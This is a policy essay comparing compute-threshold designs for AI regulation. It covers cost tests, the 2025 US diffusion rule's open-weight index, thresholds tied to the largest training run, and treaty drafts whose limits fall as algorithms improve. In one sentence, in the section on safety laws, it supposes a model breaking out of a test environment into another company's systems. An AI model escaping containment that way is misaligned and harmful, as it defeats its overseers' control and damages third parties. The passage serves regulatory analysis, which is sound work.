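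In-house chips raise a similar problem. Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay manufacturing partners close to the cost of production. By Epoch AI's estimates, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price. If a law used actual costs, Google could perform nearly six times as many operations as a buyer of H100s before reaching the same dollar threshold. Using market prices reduces this advantage, because Google also rents out its chips through its cloud service, which gives them a market price. For a chip that nobody rents, the developer would have to use the price of a comparable chip, and the choice of chip could determine whether a model near the threshold is covered.

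Outsiders usually cannot see a private company's accounts, but a regulator can demand them. New York now requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in its Department of Financial Services, and the office can decide what information to request. But a company that believes it is below the revenue floor files nothing, so the office must find any companies that are mistaken. Compute thresholds have the same weakness, as the lack of public estimates for most 2026 models shows. A cost test is easier to audit in one respect, because an auditor can take the number of rented chip-hours from invoices without knowing the utilisation or the number format.

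## The 2025 US diffusion rule: a line tied to open-weight models

The dollar floor in SB 1047 would have corresponded to more compute as computation became cheaper. A federal export rule published in January 2025 instead tied its threshold to open-weight models, which anyone can download. The rule required a licence to export the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had used at least 10^26 operations. But a closed model was exempt if its training had used less compute than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model.

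The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), dealt mostly with AI chips. Heim (2025) explains in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* that it used computing power to shape how AI spreads around the world. The bureau, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, added the control on weights mainly because a thief can copy weights anywhere in the world at once, and anyone who holds them can more easily remove a model's safeguards.

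### What entry 4E091 controlled

The control had its own entry, 4E091, in the list of restricted goods and technology. Exporters needed a licence for every destination, but an exception covered companies based in the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, under certain conditions. The bureau would normally have refused a licence for companies based anywhere else. The control also applied to models trained abroad on chips covered by American export law. Foreign customers could still use a controlled model over the internet, because doing so did not give them the weights.

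The same entry, 4E091, also limited where companies could train models. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), data centre operators with a special authorisation to import chips needed permission to train a 4E091 model outside the partner countries. Any change in the threshold would therefore have affected training sites as well as exports.

The rule counted training compute in the usual way, including fine-tuning, but it was stricter about distillation than the European guidelines. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the compute that generated the data. If that model was closed, the developer also had to count the compute used to train it.

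Suppose a company trains a small closed model with 4 × 10^25 operations, mostly on unpublished text from a larger closed model trained with 2 × 10^26. The larger model's training counts toward the small model's total, which is therefore at least 2.4 × 10^26 and above the 10^26 threshold. If the larger model had open weights, its training would not count, and the small model would stay well below the threshold.

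### How the threshold could rise

The exemption for closed models is in Note 2 to the entry. To apply it, someone first has to identify the most advanced published model, using "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". The next step is to estimate how many operations a developer would need to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. Any closed model trained with fewer operations is exempt. Together with the fixed minimum, this gives:

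threshold = the higher of 10^26 and the operations needed to match the best open-weight model

At first the second number had no effect. The bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest, had used less than half that. An openly released model would have raised the threshold only if matching that model took more than 10^26 operations.

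The estimate can differ from the compute used to train the open model. It is lower if the developer trained the model wastefully, so nobody could raise the threshold just by training a mediocre model with more compute. It is higher if the developer used efficient methods and kept them secret.

Note 2 also specifies that the number "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", so the threshold could rise but not fall. This provision was meant to give exporters certainty. Without it, a company could lawfully export a model one year and need a licence for it the next, only because a researcher had published a better training method.

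Legally, the exemption could expand without a new regulation. *The Parting Blow*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes a scale that could "float upwards" with published models. But in practice, exporters could classify a model themselves only by relying on guidance from the bureau, or on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, and the rule set no deadline for either. Otherwise they had to ask the bureau for a decision. The rule also named no benchmarks, and it referred to an aggregate of scores in the control entry but to an average in the section on classification requests. Two exporters could therefore have disagreed even about which open model was best.

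The rule would have moved the threshold, but officials would have had to measure the index. If they were slow, a model could be exempt under the rule while its developer waited for confirmation.

### Why the index was the best open model

The bureau argued that anyone who wants a powerful model to do harm has no reason to steal a closed one if a better one is free to download. Restricting the weaker model would then burden its developer without keeping the capability from anybody. The largest closed model was the wrong benchmark for the threshold, because a rival cannot download it.

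The bureau set the fixed minimum for the same reason. Models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so the bureau thought controlling them would achieve nothing, even though it found some of their capabilities worrying.

The rule cites a 2024 report by the NTIA, another Commerce Department agency, that recommended audits especially for closed models more capable than advanced open-weight ones. The NTIA wanted early warning, because closed models indicate what open ones will be able to do later. The bureau focused on a similar group of models to keep their weights from spreading.

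The rule did not restrict open models and, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), did "not in any way inhibit" the publication of weights. The bureau judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for now, citing safety researchers and small companies that build on them, and promised to keep watching. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such exemptions made the control "largely symbolic". This is a fair criticism of a policy meant to keep capabilities from spreading, since any developer could publish its model. But the rule would still have controlled a closed model far ahead of the open ones, and that model's weights would have been the most valuable to steal.

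### One release, three exemptions

An invented example shows how the index would have worked. Five closed models have each used more than 10^26 operations, and no open model is good enough to raise the threshold. A laboratory then publishes the weights of a model that scores 76 on the chosen benchmarks. Officials estimate that matching it with the best published methods would take 3 × 10^26 operations, which becomes the new threshold.

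| Closed model | Training operations | Benchmark score | Controlled before | Controlled after | Better than the open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 × 10^26 | 70 | Yes | No | No |
| B | 1.8 × 10^26 | 80 | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | 2.6 × 10^26 | 74 | Yes | No | No |
| D | 4 × 10^26 | 73 | Yes | Yes | No |
| E | 6 × 10^26 | 85 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

As soon as officials confirm the estimate, A, B and C no longer need a licence. The bureau intended this for A and C, because anyone can now download a better model. E is still more capable than the open model and still needs a licence, also as intended.

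The other two results contradict the bureau's argument. B is more capable than any model available for download, but becomes exempt because its developer needed little compute. D is weaker than the open model but remains subject to the controls because its developer used a lot of compute.

### Compute as a common scale

These errors arise because Note 2 compares models by the number of operations used to train them, although the argument behind it is about capability. In its explanation of the rule, the bureau described a different test, exempting closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". That test would have given the intended result for all five models.

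The bureau observed that closed developers had proprietary methods that gave them more capability from the same computational resources, which is a reason to doubt that ranking open and closed models by compute is fair. Because the estimate assumes published methods, a closed developer with proprietary ones can beat the best open model while using fewer operations than estimated, as in the case of B.

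The opposite error could happen if DeepSeek-V4-Pro were the most advanced open-weight model. DeepSeek trained it with about 10^25 operations, so if its published methods are enough to reproduce it, the estimate would also be about 10^25 and the threshold would stay at 10^26. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would then need a licence even if V4-Pro beat it on every benchmark. Open developers' progress raises the threshold less when they train more efficiently.

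The ban on lowering the number would have made the first error worse over time. If training became three times as efficient within a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and no better open model appeared, a new closed model trained with 2.5 × 10^26 operations could be as capable as one that would have taken 7.5 × 10^26 a year earlier. The new model would need no licence, even though it would probably be stronger than E, which would still need one.

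Comparing benchmark scores directly would fix these cases, but it could still miss specialised abilities. The bureau warned that a model trained on chemical or biological data could help non-experts make weapons. A closed model of this kind might be worth stealing because no open model has the same abilities, even if its average score on common benchmarks is mediocre.

### Foreign releases

The rule did not distinguish between open-weight models published in the US and those published abroad. A strong open-weight model from China could therefore have exempted American closed models from the control, giving foreign developers some influence over an American security rule.

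This follows from the bureau's argument, because a model's origin makes no difference to people who can download it. If the comparison were accurate, a rival country would gain little by publishing a model to loosen the rule. It would have to give away its own technology, and the closed models that became exempt would be no better than the one it had published. But if the comparison were based on compute, publishing a model might also exempt one like B.

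Frequent open releases would also shorten the period of control. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) estimates that open models catch up with closed ones in only a few months. If each release raised the threshold as intended, a closed model would usually stop being controlled within months of falling behind the closed leaders. The bureau could accept this shorter period, since one of its aims was to gain time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights spread.

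### A timetable for chips

For chips, the same rule used a threshold that rose on a fixed timetable. It limited the computing power that certain authorised companies from outside the partner countries could install in each country. The limit started at the equivalent of about 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips in early 2025 and was to rise in steps to about 320,000 in 2027. The bureau chose these figures to keep the limit about twelve months behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

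A company planning a data centre could therefore look up its limit two years ahead, while an exporter of model weights could not know which open models would be released. But the timetable relied on the bureau's forecast of how fast the largest clusters would grow. If they grew faster, authorised companies would fall further behind than intended, and if they grew more slowly, the companies could catch up. The bureau set no limits beyond 2027 and planned to review later ones every year with three other departments.

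### The rescission and later rules

Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, and the Trump administration dropped it just before that date. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had reported that the administration wanted a simpler framework. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement. The federal regulatory agenda lists the planned rescission as "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

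In its announcement, the bureau argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The think tank CNAS (2025) had supported the rule's security aims in April but reported substantial concern among international partners about its complexity and broad use of export controls. None of these objections was specifically about the open-weight index, which no exporter ever had to apply.

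The main laws adopted since then do not use this index. California, New York and Illinois use a fixed threshold, which does not change as open-weight models improve. Park (2026) reports that a voluntary federal testing framework, which the White House presented to companies in August 2026, exempts open-weight models altogether. The diffusion rule, by contrast, used open-weight models to decide which closed models to exempt.

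Safety laws have less reason than export controls to tie their thresholds to open-weight models. Once an equally good model is free to download, a thief gains little from stealing a closed model's weights, but the closed model can still cause an accident or help a user commit a crime. If it breaks out of a test environment and into another company's systems, a regulator needs the same report whether or not an equally capable open-weight model exists.

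## Covering models within a set distance of the largest training run

A regulator that wants to watch the leading developers can tie its threshold to their training runs instead of to open-weight models. This frontier-connected threshold covers every new model within a set distance of the largest training run to date. None of the laws described so far uses it, but Kumar and Manning have specified a version in enough detail to forecast how many models it would cover.

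### From a moving target to a working rule

An appendix to the 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation* described a forerunner of this rule, the option of regulating only models that go beyond those known to be safe. It did not propose a set distance from the largest training run. For comparison, it also quoted a definition by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, under which a frontier model roughly matches or exceeds the average capability of the best existing models and differs from other models in scale, design or abilities. Under either definition, a model's status depends on which other models exist.

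Both definitions compare capabilities, which are hard to judge before training. The appendix concedes that predicting whether a planned model will outperform a known-safe one is "far from straightforward". Kumar and Manning's rule compares compute instead, which developers plan in advance. It also drops the safety condition, so the threshold rises whenever somebody trains a larger model, even if nobody has tested the earlier ones. As a formula:

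threshold for a quarter = largest training run before the quarter begins ÷ 10^d

Here d is the distance in orders of magnitude, so when d is 1, the threshold is a tenth of the largest run's training compute. The rule covers any model trained during the quarter with training compute at or above the threshold, including one that breaks the record.

The current threshold under this rule depends on which estimate of the largest training run the regulator accepts. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest, which puts the threshold at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. But Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, repeats New York Times figures that put GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27, or about 50 million times as much as OpenAI's first GPT model. That multiple implies roughly 9 × 10^26 FLOP and a threshold of 9 × 10^25, close to California's fixed 10^26. A new model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations would have duties under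 the first threshold but not the second.

### A level number of new models

Kumar and Manning forecast how many new models each year would fall within three distances of the largest run:

| Distance in orders of magnitude | Threshold as a share of the largest run | New models a year, 2025 to 2028 (medians) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 per cent | 6 to 8 |
| 1 | 10 per cent | 14 to 16 |
| 1.5 | 3 per cent | 20 to 24 |

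The medians hardly change over the four years. In the same forecast, the fixed European threshold covers about 40 new models a year after 2025, and the number keeps rising. But the uncertainty is large. For a distance of one order of magnitude, the interval runs from roughly 6 to 35 models a year, so a regulator that hired staff for 15 models could end up with more than twice that many models.

Each additional half order of magnitude adds about seven or eight models, so a legislature that wanted to raise coverage from 7 models a year to 15 would have to divide the threshold by about three.

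The count stays level because it depends on how developers divide their compute, and the total cancels out. Suppose that models within the set distance account for a fraction f of the year's training compute. Let s be the largest model's share of all training compute, and let r be the average size of the models within the distance, as a fraction of the largest. Then:

number of covered models = f ÷ (r × s)

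The earlier example with twelve models near the top corresponds to 0.6 ÷ (0.25 × 0.2), and total compute appears nowhere in it.

The same formula helps to explain the wide interval. If f and r keep these invented values, the count is 34 models when the largest run takes 7 per cent of the world's training compute, 15 when it takes 16 per cent, and 6 when it takes 40 per cent. A forecaster who can only place that share between 7 and 40 per cent cannot narrow the count much further than 6 to 34.

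Kumar and Manning's retrodiction for 2020 to 2023 does little to settle this, because they based the division of compute among models partly on data from those same years. The result for a frontier-connected threshold depends almost entirely on that division.

There is some evidence that the number of models close to the largest training run is growing. In Epoch AI's data on notable models, a median of three models a year since 2010 used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run up to then. That number has grown by about 11 per cent a year, with a rapid rise between 2019 and 2024. If the 11 per cent growth continues, as in Epoch AI's median scenario, there would be six or seven such models in 2025 and nine in 2028.

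These figures are well below Kumar and Manning's 14 to 16, probably in part because Epoch AI counts fewer models and uses a longer history. They also rise by more than a third between 2025 and 2028, while Kumar and Manning's stay flat. Epoch AI's conservative and aggressive scenarios for 2030 fall on either side of Kumar and Manning's interval. A frontier-connected threshold adjusts for growth in compute, but the number of models it covers can still grow if more companies can keep up with the leader.

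### New models and old ones

The regulator's workload could grow even if the number of new models covered each year stayed level. At 15 a year, about 60 models would come under the rule from 2025 to 2028, and the regulator would have to supervise all of them if the duties attached to each model never ended. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the fixed threshold of 10^26 would cover 81 models by then, so the difference would be modest.

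To keep the total number of covered models steady as well, the law would have to stop covering models that fall below the current threshold. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for language models, a model that sets the record falls below the threshold, a tenth of the largest run, after 17 months. A model that starts at a third of the record does so after about nine months. If new models are spread evenly on a log scale between the threshold and the record, they stay covered for eight to nine months on average, and about 11 are covered at any time. That is within the range of 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues recommended for Europe.

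Ending a developer's duties once other models have overtaken its own makes more sense for some duties than for others. The developer can stop filing risk assessments for the model, but there is still reason to secure the weights, because a stolen copy is as useful to the thief as before.

### Percentages, rankings and delays

A rule that covers models within a set number of orders of magnitude of the largest training run can also be written as a percentage of that run. Ten per cent of the largest run is one order of magnitude below it, and 3 per cent is about one and a half. A percentage would probably be clearer in a statute, since most readers do not think in logarithms.

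A threshold can instead be set by rank. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a public database, defined frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute when they came out. Epoch AI reduced that to the top five during 2026. The threshold is then the compute of the tenth-largest or fifth-largest model so far. The database also has a category of "large-scale" models, which uses a fixed threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

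The ranking does not limit how many new models qualify in a year. If developers keep training larger models, each new one can enter the top five and push an older one out. With Kumar and Manning's figures of 15 models a year and fivefold growth, a top-ten rule would set the threshold at about a tenth of the largest training run. A top-five rule would set it at about a fifth, and around ten new models a year would qualify. Changing the number from ten to five in a law, unlike in a database, would end some companies' duties, so legislators would need to decide who could make the change.

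A third design sets the threshold at the size of the largest run a year earlier. If the largest run grows fivefold each year, the threshold is a fifth of the current record. The diffusion rule's limits on chips aimed for a similar delay, but this threshold would be based on past runs and would need no forecast.

A drawback of the delayed threshold is that it catches up with the record if a year passes without a larger training run. It then covers only models at least as large as the record-holder. On Epoch AI's figures, this would have happened in mid-2026, a year after Grok 4. The threshold would have risen to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, while a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would have stayed at 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

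### One developer trains a giant

A hypothetical example with ten existing models shows how an exceptionally large training run affects each design. In units of 10^25 FLOP, model A used 40, B 30, C 20, D 15, E 9, F 6, G 5, H 3.5, I 1.5 and J 0.8. The largest run a year ago used 8. Each of the ten developers is planning a new model that will use as much compute as its existing one. Then an eleventh developer completes model K with 4 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times as much as A.

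| Threshold set at | Before K | Plans covered | After K | Plans covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the largest run | 4 × 10^25 | A to G | 4 × 10^26 | A |
| 3 per cent of the largest run | 1.2 × 10^25 | A to I | 1.2 × 10^26 | A to D |
| The fifth-largest model | 9 × 10^25 | A to E | 1.5 × 10^26 | A to D |
| The largest run a year earlier | 8 × 10^25 | A to E | 8 × 10^25 at first, 4 × 10^27 after a year | A to E at first, none after a year |

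Kumar and Manning's rule stops covering six of its seven models at the start of the next quarter, and it still covers A only because A is exactly on the threshold. The loss is temporary if the others keep growing. At fivefold annual growth, five of the ten developers are covered again after a year, and all seven after 17 months, when A's developer matches K.

The ranking is the most stable, because K takes one place in the top five and displaces only E. But if K's developer then releases four more models of the same size, its models fill the top five, and the ranking covers none of the other ten plans. Counting only each developer's largest model would prevent this.

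The delay gives everyone a year's notice but then has the most severe effect. After the year ends, the threshold equals K's full size, so even a developer that increased its compute fivefold during that year is exempt.

A small change would make the frontier-connected rule less fragile. If the regulator measured distance from the second-placed developer's largest run, one company could no longer move the threshold far on its own. The threshold would have risen from 3 × 10^25 (a tenth of B) before K appeared to 4 × 10^25 (a tenth of A) afterwards, and only H would have fallen below it.

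Existing hardware could perform a run like K. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. If the whole data centre trained one model for 100 days, at 40 per cent utilisation and with 16-bit numbers, it would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times Grok 4's total. The frontier-connected threshold would then rise to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed within.

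Companies have good reasons not to use their chips this way, since they also need the chips for experiments and for serving customers. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that it would have been "pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI to tie up about half of its chips for three months. An exceptional run is therefore more likely to come from a company with few customers and a large cluster.

The record for the largest run may also stop rising. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less pre-training compute than its predecessor, according to Transformer, because post-training was a cheaper way to improve the model at the time. If all the leading developers did the same, the threshold would stay where it was, and stronger new models could fall below it. A regulator could use the largest run of the past two years instead of the largest ever, so that old records eventually expire. But the threshold could then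 fall, and developers might acquire duties they had not expected.

### Whether position is what matters

Kumar and Manning acknowledge that their rule is better than a fixed threshold only if a model's risk depends on its position relative to the frontier. In the invented example, the planned successors to B and G would be as capable after K as before it, so a regulator worried about what they can do has no reason to exempt them.

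A regulator worried about unfamiliar abilities at a new scale may be right to move staff to K, but a tenfold jump in the threshold is still hard to justify. B to G were within a tenth of the frontier one day and outside that range the next, though nobody had learned anything new about them.

Open-weight models add to the difficulty. *Frontier AI Regulation* warns that a developer could publish a model just below a compute threshold and someone else could then train it past the threshold. The appendix suggests minimal requirements for the open release of models one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold. A rising threshold increases the amount of further training that can be done before the model is covered. Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP when the threshold is 9 × 10^25. A company that immediately trains it further is covered once it has added 10^25.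 If the company waits a year and the threshold grows fivefold to 4.5 × 10^26, it can add 3.6 × 10^26 and remain exempt.

### Knowing before training starts

A developer planning a run above today's threshold cannot be sure that the run will be covered. If the threshold is 9 × 10^25 today, it could be the same in a year, or it could be 4.5 × 10^26 if the largest runs grow fivefold, so coverage is uncertain for any run planned between those two numbers.

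Even specialists find it hard to predict the size of the largest training run. One expected no pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027 (You, 2025). GPT-6 Astra came close to that size in 2026, if the published figure counts mainly pre-training.

Because many large runs last longer than three months, a statute would also have to specify whether the threshold is the one in force when training starts or when it finishes. Suppose that F's developer starts training when the threshold is 4 × 10^25, and K appears halfway through, raising the threshold above F. F stays covered if the starting date counts. If the finishing date counts, F's developer is freed from the duties, but only after months of preparing to meet them. The starting date seems better because some of the most useful duties, such as protecting the weights from theft, apply during training. However, two identical models finished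 in the same week could then have different duties.

Secrecy is less of a problem than it might seem. If a company completes a record run without announcing it, the regulator sets the threshold too low, based on an old record, and the law covers more models than intended. If the regulator overestimates the record, the threshold is too high and the law covers too few. If the record were overstated tenfold, which Epoch AI considers possible even for its "likely" estimates, the threshold would equal the true size of the largest run, and every other existing model would be below it.

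The delayed threshold makes planning easiest, because the runs that determine it have already taken place. A regulator could publish the thresholds for the next four quarters on the first day of each year, and a developer could check its budget against them before ordering chips. The regulator could avoid the problem that K caused by setting the threshold at a tenth of the previous year's largest run instead of at its full size, but this would cover more models. With fivefold annual growth, the threshold would be a fiftieth of the current record, or 1.7 orders of magnitude below it, and Kumar and Manning's figures suggest that about 25 new models a year would qualify.

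## Proposals that lower the line as algorithms improve

A threshold meant to identify models with a particular capability has to fall as training methods improve, whereas one tied to the largest training run keeps rising.

If a model needs 10^26 operations to reach such a capability today, and this amount falls threefold a year, then in three years it will need 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24. The threshold would have to fall by the same factor to keep covering models with that capability. A threshold that rose with the largest training runs, which grow 4.6-fold a year, would by then be near 10^28, about 2,600 times the lowered threshold. At the October 2026 transaction price for H100 chips, a 16-bit run of 3.7 × 10^24 operations costs about $7 million, compared with $192 million for 10^26.

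### How fast the requirement falls

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues on the initial training of language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a similar 2025 guess of about fourfold from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

In Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho now favours a higher number, guessing tenfold a year for all training, including post-training. The essay also reviews a statistical study by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts results from different benchmarks on a common scale. The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that wants governments to be able to halt AI development. For *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, MIRI researcher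 Aaron Scher looked for the least compute that any model had yet used to reach a given benchmark score. The 60-fold figure in the title is a weighted average; the median is 16-fold, and Scher's overall guess is 20-fold.

| Estimate | Method | Yearly reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model, initial training only | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Statistical model, mostly initial training | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
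| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Statistical model, mostly initial training | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| The same paper | Models that match earlier ones with less compute | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Scher, 2025 | Least compute yet used for a given score | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Ho, 2026 | Overall judgement, all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The ranges are wide because few models have both a known training compute and a score on a test that has stayed useful for years. Comparing only two models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Ho points out that this would imply a fivefold improvement every month, or more than 200-millionfold a year. A statute that lowered its threshold whenever a new model matched an older one with less compute would have cut it to around a fifth that month, even though Grok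 4 may just have used its compute badly.

The uncertainty compounds over time. Under Ho's interval, a capability that initially requires 10^26 operations could require anywhere between 8 × 10^20 and 1.25 × 10^25 after three years. If a law divided its threshold by three each year but the compute required fell by a factor of ten each year, the threshold would be 37 times too high after three years. If the compute required only halved each year, the threshold would be more than three times too low and would cover models without the capability. A regulator that tests models and adjusts the threshold to the results does not have to commit to any rate.

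### A proposed ban above 10^24

MIRI's draft treaty would leave the adjustment to officials. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers could build it safely. The limits on training are much lower than in any of the laws described so far:

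| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 | Ban |
| Above 10^23, for further training of models that predate the agreement | Ban |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and only methods on an approved list |
| Below 10^22 | No oversight |

The separate limit on further training is for models that governments can no longer recall. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models using more than 10^24 operations, and anyone could download many of them.

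The main limit of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the European threshold and a third of DeepSeek-V3's training compute. Scher and colleagues set it below the level at which they expected models to be dangerous, partly to leave a buffer for better algorithms. A tenfold buffer would last about two years if algorithms improved threefold a year, but only nine months at Scher's estimate of 20-fold a year.

Inspectors also need to find the chips. The draft would require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. But as algorithms improve, smaller clusters become dangerous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022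 would take about 1,000 two years later. At that rate, the limit of 16 would have to fall below one chip within three years.

Monitoring would eventually have to include home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could do this and think it would be wrong to try. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) also concludes that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

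The draft would therefore ban some research to keep the compute requirement from falling. The ban would cover research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on training across many scattered clusters and on more efficient AI chips. Another reason for the ban is that progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of average progress. A regulator that lowered its threshold once a year could respond to such a jump far too late.

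### Who could change the limits

Some progress would probably continue despite the ban, so the draft lets a technical body propose new limits. The body could test models trained within the existing limits to see what a given amount of compute now achieves. It would also watch for new ways of using old models, since a better prompting method can raise a model's abilities without more training. Either kind of evidence could justify a change.

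In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately, but only for thirty days. After that, the change would need approval from the Executive Council, which would start with only the United States and China as members and decide by consensus. Either country could also veto the technical body's ordinary changes.

Scher and colleagues value the consensus rule because it makes the limits hard to relax, but it also makes them just as hard to tighten. If the technical body cut the main limit to 10^23 after an alarming test result, either country could restore the 10^24 limit a month later by withholding its approval. The draft could instead keep an emergency reduction in force until both countries agreed to lift it, though this would give one official a great deal of power over both countries' AI industries.

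An earlier treaty draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), is more explicit about the direction of change. It also proposed a ban above 10^24 operations, with regulation from 10^21, and its summary states that both thresholds will need to come down as algorithms improve. Member states would review the ban at least once a year. A future international agency would adjust both thresholds, but the treaty contains no formula or rate for doing so.

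Miotti's and MIRI's draft treaties both ban training above 10^24 operations, but MIRI's is more permissive because it came two years later. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model trained with 10^24 operations in November 2025 would be as capable as one trained with 9 × 10^24 in November 2023. MIRI's limit would have needed to be about 1.1 × 10^23 operations to be as strict as Miotti's.

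### Caps at a fixed number

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) gives an example with a much higher cap of 10^27 operations. The US government would ask every company that is based in the country, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop new training runs that might exceed the cap. The cap is twice the compute of Grok 4 and close to the figure reported for GPT-6 Astra, so it would have allowed nearly all models trained so far.

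A fixed cap loosens as methods improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after three years a run of 10^27 operations would produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^28 when the cap began. At tenfold yearly progress, it would have taken 10^30. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear treaties as a precedent for numerical limits, including a 1974 agreement that capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. Such limits prevent disputes about what a treaty means. But unlike the energy in a kiloton, the capability that a given number of operations can produce grows each year.

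Aguirre's way of counting compute slows the loosening of the cap somewhat, because a distilled model's total includes the compute used to train the larger model. Ho describes an early distilled model, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. Aguirre's rule would not count that saving, so the cap would have to fall only to offset other improvements.

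Aguirre would also bar developers from running a model faster than 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at full speed. This addresses a risk that lowering the training threshold cannot. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that letting a model compute for longer before it answers can greatly change the risk without more training.

The thresholds proposed for a ban still differ by a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify thresholds: 10^24 from MIRI, 10^25 from Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10^27 from both Aguirre and Miotti. The Miotti figure evidently comes from a different proposal than the 2023 treaty. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they would take more than six years to make up a factor of a thousand. For the next few years, the choice of starting number could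 therefore matter more than whether the cap falls.

### Two effects of the same improvement

Better algorithms also help the developers who already lead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model a developer's results in two steps:

performance = a(h(money))

Here h converts money into operations and improves as hardware gets cheaper, while a converts operations into performance and improves with better algorithms. Progress in either has an access effect and a performance effect. The access effect lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect produces a better model for a given budget, which benefits large developers as well as small ones.

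An invented example shows both effects. A capability takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train with today's methods, and this requirement falls threefold a year. A large company always trains with 10^26 operations, a start-up with 10^25 and a university with 10^23. The company reaches the capability after one year, the start-up after about three and the university after about seven. By the time the start-up gets there, the company's 10^26 operations produce a model that would take 3 × 10^27 with today's methods, and that model has capabilities nobody has seen before. In practice the gap usually widens, because the largest developers also increase their budgets faster than others and keep some of their methods secret.

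A regulator concerned about start-ups and universities needs a threshold that falls as algorithms improve. To watch for new capabilities, it needs a threshold close to the training compute of the company developing them, and that threshold has to rise as the company uses more compute. If the company kept training at 10^26 operations, a threshold just below that would continue to cover it, even as its models improved each year.

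Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first among the largest developers, so they recommend overseeing those developers and using the time before others catch up to build defences. For example, a company with a stronger model can find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker models. In biotechnology, attack may be so much easier than defence that a head start does not help. In such cases, they suggest that governments may have to restrict the spread of the capability. Their argument therefore supports a falling threshold only for capabilities that society cannot defend against in time.

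### Universities and small firms

The obvious objection to a falling threshold is that it soon covers people with little money and few staff. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a threshold that starts at 10^26 operations and follows it down reaches 10^23 after three years. A well-funded university laboratory could afford a run of that size, which costs less than $200,000 at October 2026 prices. Epoch AI already knew of hundreds of models that large in 2025.

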